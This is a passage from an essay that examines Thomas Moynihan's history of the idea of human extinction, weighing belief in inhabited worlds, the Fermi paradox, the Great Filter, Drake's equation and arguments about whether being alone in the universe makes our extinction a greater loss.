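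This reply accounts well for the consensus, but it makes pluralism less of a barrier to the idea of extinction and more of a comfort for people who had already thought of it. In his latest book, Moynihan himself writes that people used to "palliate" the prospect of human extinction by claiming that our species must return somewhere. The writer Arthur Koestler even suggested in 1953 that fear of extinction came first, and that worry about the hydrogen bomb might be one reason for the sudden interest in life on other stars.

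### Whewell's empty universe

If other inhabited worlds were a comfort, people who stopped believing in them should have worried more about human extinction. William Whewell, a philosopher and historian of science and an Anglican clergyman, is a good test case. In *Of the Plurality of Worlds*, published anonymously in 1853, he argued that the other planets probably have no intelligent inhabitants. He pointed to geological evidence that humans have existed for only a tiny part of Earth's history. If God left nearly all of past time without rational creatures, he reasoned, God could as easily leave nearly all of space without them.

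So Whewell argued from the absence of intelligent life in Earth's past to its absence on other worlds, as Moynihan's account would predict. But he did not worry that human extinction would leave the universe without intelligent life. He was defending the Christian belief that God has a special relationship with humanity, and someone who holds that belief would find being alone in the universe more reassuring than alarming.

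Lucretius is the opposite case, since he thought the gods took no interest in us but believed in other peoples on other worlds. D'Holbach believed in neither God nor humanlike aliens, and he is the one who reportedly saw that our disappearance would be final. Three people are far too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that belief in either providence or inhabited worlds could be enough to keep someone calm. If so, the decline of pluralism would have mattered mainly to people who had already given up on providence.

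### How Moynihan finds his cases

Testing this would take a larger sample, which Moynihan's method isn't designed to produce. He told 80,000 Hours that he reads through older works and searches newer ones for "extinction" and related words. He can't read ancient Greek, so he depends on translations and other scholars for the Greeks. He also pointed out that the surviving record comes mostly from a privileged few, and advised listeners to distrust intellectual history about as much as they distrust moral philosophy.

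To find out whether belief in aliens made a difference, we would have to look up what the people who wrote about extinction thought about other planets, and compare those who believed with those who doubted. Searching for "extinction" is a sensible way to find these writers, but it isn't enough to make that comparison. Moynihan's "Precambrian rabbit" test doesn't help either, because we can't tell from the absence of an ancient thinker like Toby Ord which belief kept people from the idea of human extinction.

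Studying how people thought about the end of humanity in cultures that never believed the planets were inhabited might help to separate the causes. The latest book keeps to the Western scientific tradition, although Moynihan mentions that the Kulin peoples of south-eastern Australia believed the universe would end if they stopped exchanging axes.

### Other explanations

Several other histories explain the idea of human extinction without referring to inhabited worlds, including one by Moynihan. In The MIT Press Reader's *The Classification of Humankind, and the Birth of Population Science*, he argues that the new study of population led people to see humanity as a biological species. Carl Linnaeus included humans in his classification of nature from 1735, "the human species" became a common phrase, and a species can die out. Hume's remark comes from an essay on population, so this explanation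 fits him better than a change of mind about aliens does.

Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of *X-Risk*, gives Darwin the main role in the English-speaking world, because he made extinction a regular result of slow changes and so let people treat it as a long-term risk they could plan against. Harper's main complaint is that Moynihan leaves out eugenics, the movement to control human breeding, whose supporters were preoccupied with the end of humanity. Eugenics is also relevant to the dates. In 1926, the year of Jeans's lecture, the biologist Ronald Fisher was asking whether it could stop civilisations from decaying. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* links the fears of that decade to a pandemic, a world war and startling new technology. So even in the 1920s, when belief in a crowded universe really was failing, people had more immediate reasons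 to worry.

The philosopher Émile Torres gives the fullest rival account in *Human Extinction* (2024), which follows the idea from the earliest Greek philosophers to the present. Torres's Salon article *We’re all gonna die!* (2023) sets out the main argument more briefly. Torres agrees with Moynihan that the ancients thought of extinction as temporary. Xenophanes, for example, believed that floods regularly wipe out humanity and that it always returns. But Torres argues that in later centuries it was Christianity that made extinction seem impossible, because if every person is immortal, humanity must be too, and God's plan can't be completed without us. On this account, permanent extinction became a serious idea in the 1800s because educated people began to lose their faith and because physicists realised in the 1850s that the second law of thermodynamics meant the Sun would burn out.

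Torres's explanation fits Whewell, Wright and Dick. Wright and Dick both looked to God for what would follow the end of the world. It fits d'Holbach and Hume less well, since they wrote well before the 1800s. Torres regards the disasters people imagined before the 1850s as speculation that few took seriously. That may be true of the comets and plagues, but d'Holbach's point was that the loss would be permanent, whatever caused it.

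The expectation that the Sun would die didn't end the belief in inhabited worlds either. Flammarion's *Astronomie populaire* (1880) includes an engraving of the last human family frozen to death, but he still found comfort in other humanities. In 1872 the French socialist Louis-Auguste Blanqui had gone further, promising everyone exact doubles on other worlds, "even in trousers and vest". Wright had needed heaven as well as his 170 million worlds, but Blanqui and Flammarion relied on endless worlds to make up for the loss of this one. They are clearer examples of cosmic nonchalance than most of the writers Moynihan quotes from the 1600s and 1700s, yet they wrote in the century his timeline labels "cosmic loneliness".

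## Fermi's question and what being alone would add to the stakes

Flammarion took comfort in other humanities without any sign that they existed. By 1950 the lack of a sign had become a puzzle. In his essay for The Conversation, Moynihan describes the physicist Enrico Fermi walking to lunch at Los Alamos with colleagues from the atomic bomb project. They were laughing at a *New Yorker* cartoon in which little green men steal the city's rubbish bins. Over lunch Fermi asked, "Where, then, is everybody?", and the others knew he meant aliens.

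The Fermi paradox is the tension between the expectation that advanced civilisations should be common and the absence of any sign of them. Fermi only asked the question. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler later developed it into an argument, according to Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. It goes roughly like this:

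1. Our galaxy has a huge number of planets where life could start.
2. On enough of them, life does start and eventually produces a civilisation that can travel between stars.
3. Even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about a hundred times older than that, so the first travellers have had plenty of time to get here.
4. At least one civilisation would have used that time to spread, and we would have noticed.
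5. We have noticed nothing.

So at least one of the first four statements is false. Moynihan says in FUTURES Podcast's *Humanity’s Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan* that scientists began to take the problem seriously only in the 1980s, after the optimism of the early searches for alien signals had faded.

### Brains and elephants' noses

Moynihan thinks people could ask Fermi's question only once the belief in a crowded universe had weakened. Thomas Dick would have seen no puzzle, because he was sure that other worlds were inhabited. But the second premise keeps part of the old belief, since a silent sky is surprising only to someone who expects minds to arise in many places. Moynihan calls this expectation the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", a name he takes from Charles Lineweaver.

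Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, describes the "Planet of the Apes" hypothesis, which holds that human-like intelligence is an evolutionary niche and that other species will evolve to fill it if it becomes vacant. He named it after the 1968 film, in which apes learn to talk, farm and shoot after a nuclear war has left humans foraging. Lineweaver often heard this idea in public debates at his university, where most of the invited experts assumed that life, once started, would get smarter until it built a radio telescope. He asked Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for aliens in 1960, for the best evidence for it. Drake pointed to fossils, which he thought showed brains growing steadily throughout evolution.

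Lineweaver answers that we chose to plot brain size because ours is extreme. If elephants plotted the length of their ancestors' noses, they would find a steady rise towards elephants. Most groups that split off from our line kept brains of about the same relative size. Dolphins are an exception, but the last ancestor they shared with us, about 85 million years ago, already had a head, a small brain and a long inheritance of genes for altering it. So Lineweaver doesn't count dolphins as an independent trial, and aliens would share none of this inheritance.

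This is a good reason not to infer alien minds from the fossil record, but it isn't evidence that they are rare. Carl Sagan argued that there may be many routes to a creature able to build a radio telescope, and that although each is unlikely, their combined probability may be substantial. Lineweaver's argument doesn't rule that out. Lineweaver is also fairly optimistic about life itself, and has defended an estimate that about 10% of Earth-like planets have it.

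The argument is also less damaging to Diderot, who expected humans to evolve again on Earth. The animals that survived us would share our inheritance, so the dolphins are better evidence for a second clever species here than for one on another planet. That species wouldn't be human, since extinct species don't evolve again.

On FUTURES Podcast, Moynihan named the biologist Simon Conway Morris as the nearest thing he could think of to a modern believer in cosmic nonchalance. Conway Morris thinks evolution produces the same solutions so often that something like us was bound to appear. But according to Moynihan, even Conway Morris says it would be rash to presume that there are humans elsewhere.

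### Two conclusions from a silent sky

In his essay for The Conversation, Moynihan draws two conclusions from the lack of any sign of alien life. One is that we are "responsible for the entire fate of human value", because nobody else is there. The other is that in looking at dead space "we may just be looking into our own future". The first assumes that life or intelligence rarely starts, and the second that it starts often but doesn't last.

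Our extinction may be a greater loss if we are alone, and it is more likely if civilisations usually destroy themselves. The essay doesn't mention that the more we rely on one of these to explain why we see no other civilisations, the less we need the other.

The economist Robin Hanson made that competition explicit in *The Great Filter* (1998), which lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across space: a suitable star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage and an explosion of colonies. As far as we can see, nothing among a billion trillion stars has completed all nine. At least one step must therefore be extremely hard. Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes the whole path so hard.

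Suppose there are *S* stars, that each has a chance *b* of producing something at our stage, and that anything at our stage has a chance *a* of spreading visibly. (The symbols aren't Hanson's.) The expected number of visible civilisations is *S* × *b* × *a*, and the silence suggests this isn't much more than one. Let *S* be 10²¹. If *b* is one in a million, *a* can't be much more than one in 10¹⁵, which would be terrible news. But if *b* is one in 10²¹, we can't infer anything about *a* from the silence.

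So evidence that life or intelligence rarely arises weakens the warning about our future, and evidence that it arises easily strengthens it. This is why Hanson thought that finding extraterrestrials would probably be bad news. In April 2025, scientists reported a possible sign of life on K2-18b, a planet 124 light years away. The James Webb telescope had apparently detected one of two gases that, on Earth, only living things make. In his essay for Big Think, Moynihan called the evidence "shaky" and urged caution because people have so often wanted such things to be true. By Hanson's reasoning, they should perhaps want it less, because if life had started independently that close to us, its origin would be unlikely to be the hard step. The discovery would still give no evidence of how often life becomes intelligent.

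We can't judge the difficulty of the past steps by how long they took. Hanson showed why with the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the last three take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. The hundred-hour lock takes about as long as the ten-hour one because we are considering only the successful attempts. Survivors looking back on their own history should therefore find its hard steps at roughly even intervals, and the fossil record does look something like that.

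Mills and colleagues accept that the spacing fits, but suggest that none of the steps was especially improbable and that each had to wait until the planet's surface could support it. They don't claim to have refuted the idea of hard steps. If they are right, though, something like us is a probable outcome on a planet with Earth's history, and Hanson's argument makes the silence more ominous. Mills's co-author Adam Frank, an astrophysicist, had urged an audience at Google in 2018 to think about climate change against this cosmic background. But Mills and colleagues also note that most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by their failure, because they have searched so little of the sky. If the silence isn't puzzling, no filter is needed to explain it.

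Even a filter ahead of us needn't mean extinction. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that exponential growth can't be sustained, so civilisations may stop expanding or collapse before they fill the galaxy. A small, stable civilisation could last for a long time without us detecting it. Hanson replies that a few colonists are enough to start an expansion, even if everyone else stays at home. It seems plausible that one civilisation would never expand this way, but that's a lot to assume about all of them.

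### How likely is it that we are alone?

The usual way to estimate the number of civilisations is Drake's equation:

*N* = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n* × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*_c × *L*

Here *N* is the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, *R* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*ₚ is the share of stars with planets, and *n* is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three terms are the share of habitable planets that develop life, the share of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the share of planets with intelligent life that become detectable. *L* is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

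Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor when estimating the number of civilisations. Suppose the galaxy has 100 billion suitable planets, and we think it equally likely that a civilisation arises on one in a thousand or on one in a trillion trillion. The average estimate is then 50 million civilisations, but there is still about an even chance that we're alone.

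They therefore gave each term a range of values and combined the ranges by repeatedly drawing from them at random. They did this once with estimates from the published literature and once with ranges based on their own reading of the science. They then adjusted the results for the fact that we have seen no other civilisations. The size of this adjustment depends on how easily we would notice them.

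| | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| After allowing for the silence | 53–99.6% | 39–85% |

With their own ranges, the average number of civilisations in the galaxy is about 27 million, while the median is 0.32.

They also conclude that the silence is weak evidence about our own survival. It should make us lower our estimates mainly for the terms we knew least about, and the most uncertain by far is how often life begins. The possible values of *L* cover a much narrower range, so the silence should change our estimate of it less.

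These results depend heavily on the origin of life, for which the paper allows a range of dozens of powers of ten. The share of habitable planets on which life begins can't exceed one but can be arbitrarily small, so the less we claim to know about it, the higher the estimated chance that we are alone. If we were confident that life begins on at least one habitable planet in a hundred, and kept the paper's ranges for the other terms, we would put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at practically zero. The percentages therefore mostly reflect ignorance about chemistry. That is no objection to them if the ignorance is real, as it seems to be, but they don't show that the universe is empty.

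More recent work has focused on signals. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) sets out how to calculate the chance of at least one detection, so that an unsuccessful search rules out some combinations of values in Drake's equation. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) models the chance that emissions from another planet would have reached us during our own space age, and points out that 60 years of silence is much less puzzling than 6,000 would be. Both papers help explain why we have heard nothing, but they do less to explain why nobody has come, which was Hart and Tipler's problem, because visitors could have arrived at any time in the past few billion years.

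### Would it be worse to lose the only ones?

The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane, in *Anybody Out There?* (2016), argues that the importance of our extinction depends almost entirely on whether we are alone. He separates how bad something is from how important it is. Nuclear war would be awful whether or not we are alone, because of the suffering and deaths and because billions of future people would never live. But he thinks importance depends on what else exists, and in a universe full of intelligent life, our end would be "no more than a sad footnote". Similarly, if Elizabethan England had produced several other writers as great as Shakespeare, *Hamlet* would be just as wonderful, but losing an early copy would matter less.

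Kahane's longer paper, "Our Cosmic Insignificance" (2014), uses the same idea to argue against the common view that we don't matter because the universe is so big. Size alone doesn't make us matter less, because empty space contains nothing of value. If we are the only thing of value, he concludes, our efforts to avert disaster have "a cosmic urgency" in addition to our ordinary reasons for making them.

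That is cosmic nonchalance in reverse, and the same objection applies. As with Dick's trillions, neighbours on other worlds don't make the loss to the dead, or to future people, any smaller. Kahane agrees about how bad the loss would be but adds a ranking, and it isn't obvious why a ranking should change what we do. A firefighter has no less reason to save a family because other houses are burning, unless they could save the people in those houses instead, but we can't save another civilisation in place of our own.

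Being alone could still make the loss larger in two ways. First, some things, such as reason or love, might disappear altogether, as when the last copy of a book is destroyed. Second, there would be no one else to settle the stars that our descendants would have settled. If we are not alone and Hanson is right about expansion, other civilisations might eventually settle them, which would make our extinction a smaller loss. This second reason holds even for someone who only adds up lives, but it depends on our descendants spreading widely and on the other civilisations being near enough to take their place.

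Moynihan plainly has something like this second reason in mind. He told FUTURES Podcast that lifeless planets bathed in starlight are "wasted real estate" and that we have almost a duty to use the energy. He finds similar language in Bruno and Chambers, who inferred that space *must* be full because emptiness would be a waste. Moynihan avoids their wishful thinking by inferring instead that we should fill it. But he still needs their premise that an empty planet is bad, and someone who thinks we should make people's lives go well but have no duty to create more people can reject that premise.

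He also says that, without evidence of anyone else, we should act as if we were the only intelligent beings. The argument doesn't need an assumption that strong. If there is even a one in three chance that we are alone, the expected loss includes about a third of any extra loss from being alone, and a third of a loss as large as an empty galaxy would be enough for the argument.

What "alone" means depends on what we value. Moynihan came to think that his book had overemphasized humanity, and in the FUTURES Podcast interview he accepts that other species, and perhaps complexity itself, have value of their own. In his view, humans matter especially because they are the only creatures we know of that can judge what is valuable and correct their mistakes. He calls this "value centrism", as opposed to human-centrism.

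On this view, a plague that spared the animals, as in *The Last Man*, wouldn't end all value in the universe even if there were no life beyond Earth. When Kahane writes that we might be facing the end of all value, he is imagining the death of all life on Earth, which is much harder to bring about than human extinction.

### Nonchalance in an infinite universe

Cosmic nonchalance has a modern version that applies however far away other inhabited worlds are. Cosmologists don't know whether the universe is infinite. If it is, and if every possible arrangement of matter occurs somewhere, then it contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. In "Infinite Ethics", the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that nothing we do could then change the total. If we judge acts by the total, we have no reason to prefer one act to another, a result he called "infinitarian paralysis".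 Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that the term fits the old cosmic nonchalance just as well.

He also mentioned a 2003 paper by Quentin Smith with the even stranger result that if your dead body has any value at all, being dead is infinitely more valuable than your life, because the body's atoms last for ever. That is another reason to distrust this way of adding up value.

Moynihan answers the paralysis by arguing that the part of the universe we can affect is almost certainly finite, and too small for something as intricate as human history to happen in it twice. Physics supports him. One reader explains in a comment on Kahane's post that, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, even at the speed of light we couldn't reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light years away.

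But our finite reach isn't a sufficient answer, because it is part of the cause of the problem. As in Bruno's infinite universe, a finite loss doesn't change the total. Moynihan needs a further rule for comparing outcomes. Let *E* be the value of everything beyond our reach, and let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the value of the part within reach if humanity survives and if it doesn't. If *E* is infinite, we can't rank the outcomes by comparing *R*₁ + *E* with *R*₂ + *E*. But *E* is the same whatever we do, so we can ignore it and compare *R*₁ with *R*₂.

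His reply mostly works with that rule. But he admits that the physics could be wrong, and even a tiny chance that our actions have infinite effects would bring the problem back. Blanqui's doubles are another difficulty, because if infinitely many exact copies of me face the same choice and all decide as I do, it isn't clear that I should consider only what happens near me.

Human history probably won't repeat itself within our reach, but that is an objection only to someone who expects *us* to come back. Someone nonchalant about extinction could be satisfied with different creatures who cared about some of the same things. To judge whether there are any, we have to return to Lineweaver and the origin of life.

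Moynihan avoids the problem of infinite value by ignoring everything out of our reach, but this rule also limits what he and Kahane can say about being alone. If we may ignore unreachable things when they are infinitely valuable, we should also ignore them when they are worth nothing. Whether there are aliens 20 billion light years away then makes no difference to how bad our extinction would be. Only aliens near enough to settle the stars we could settle could change the size of the loss.
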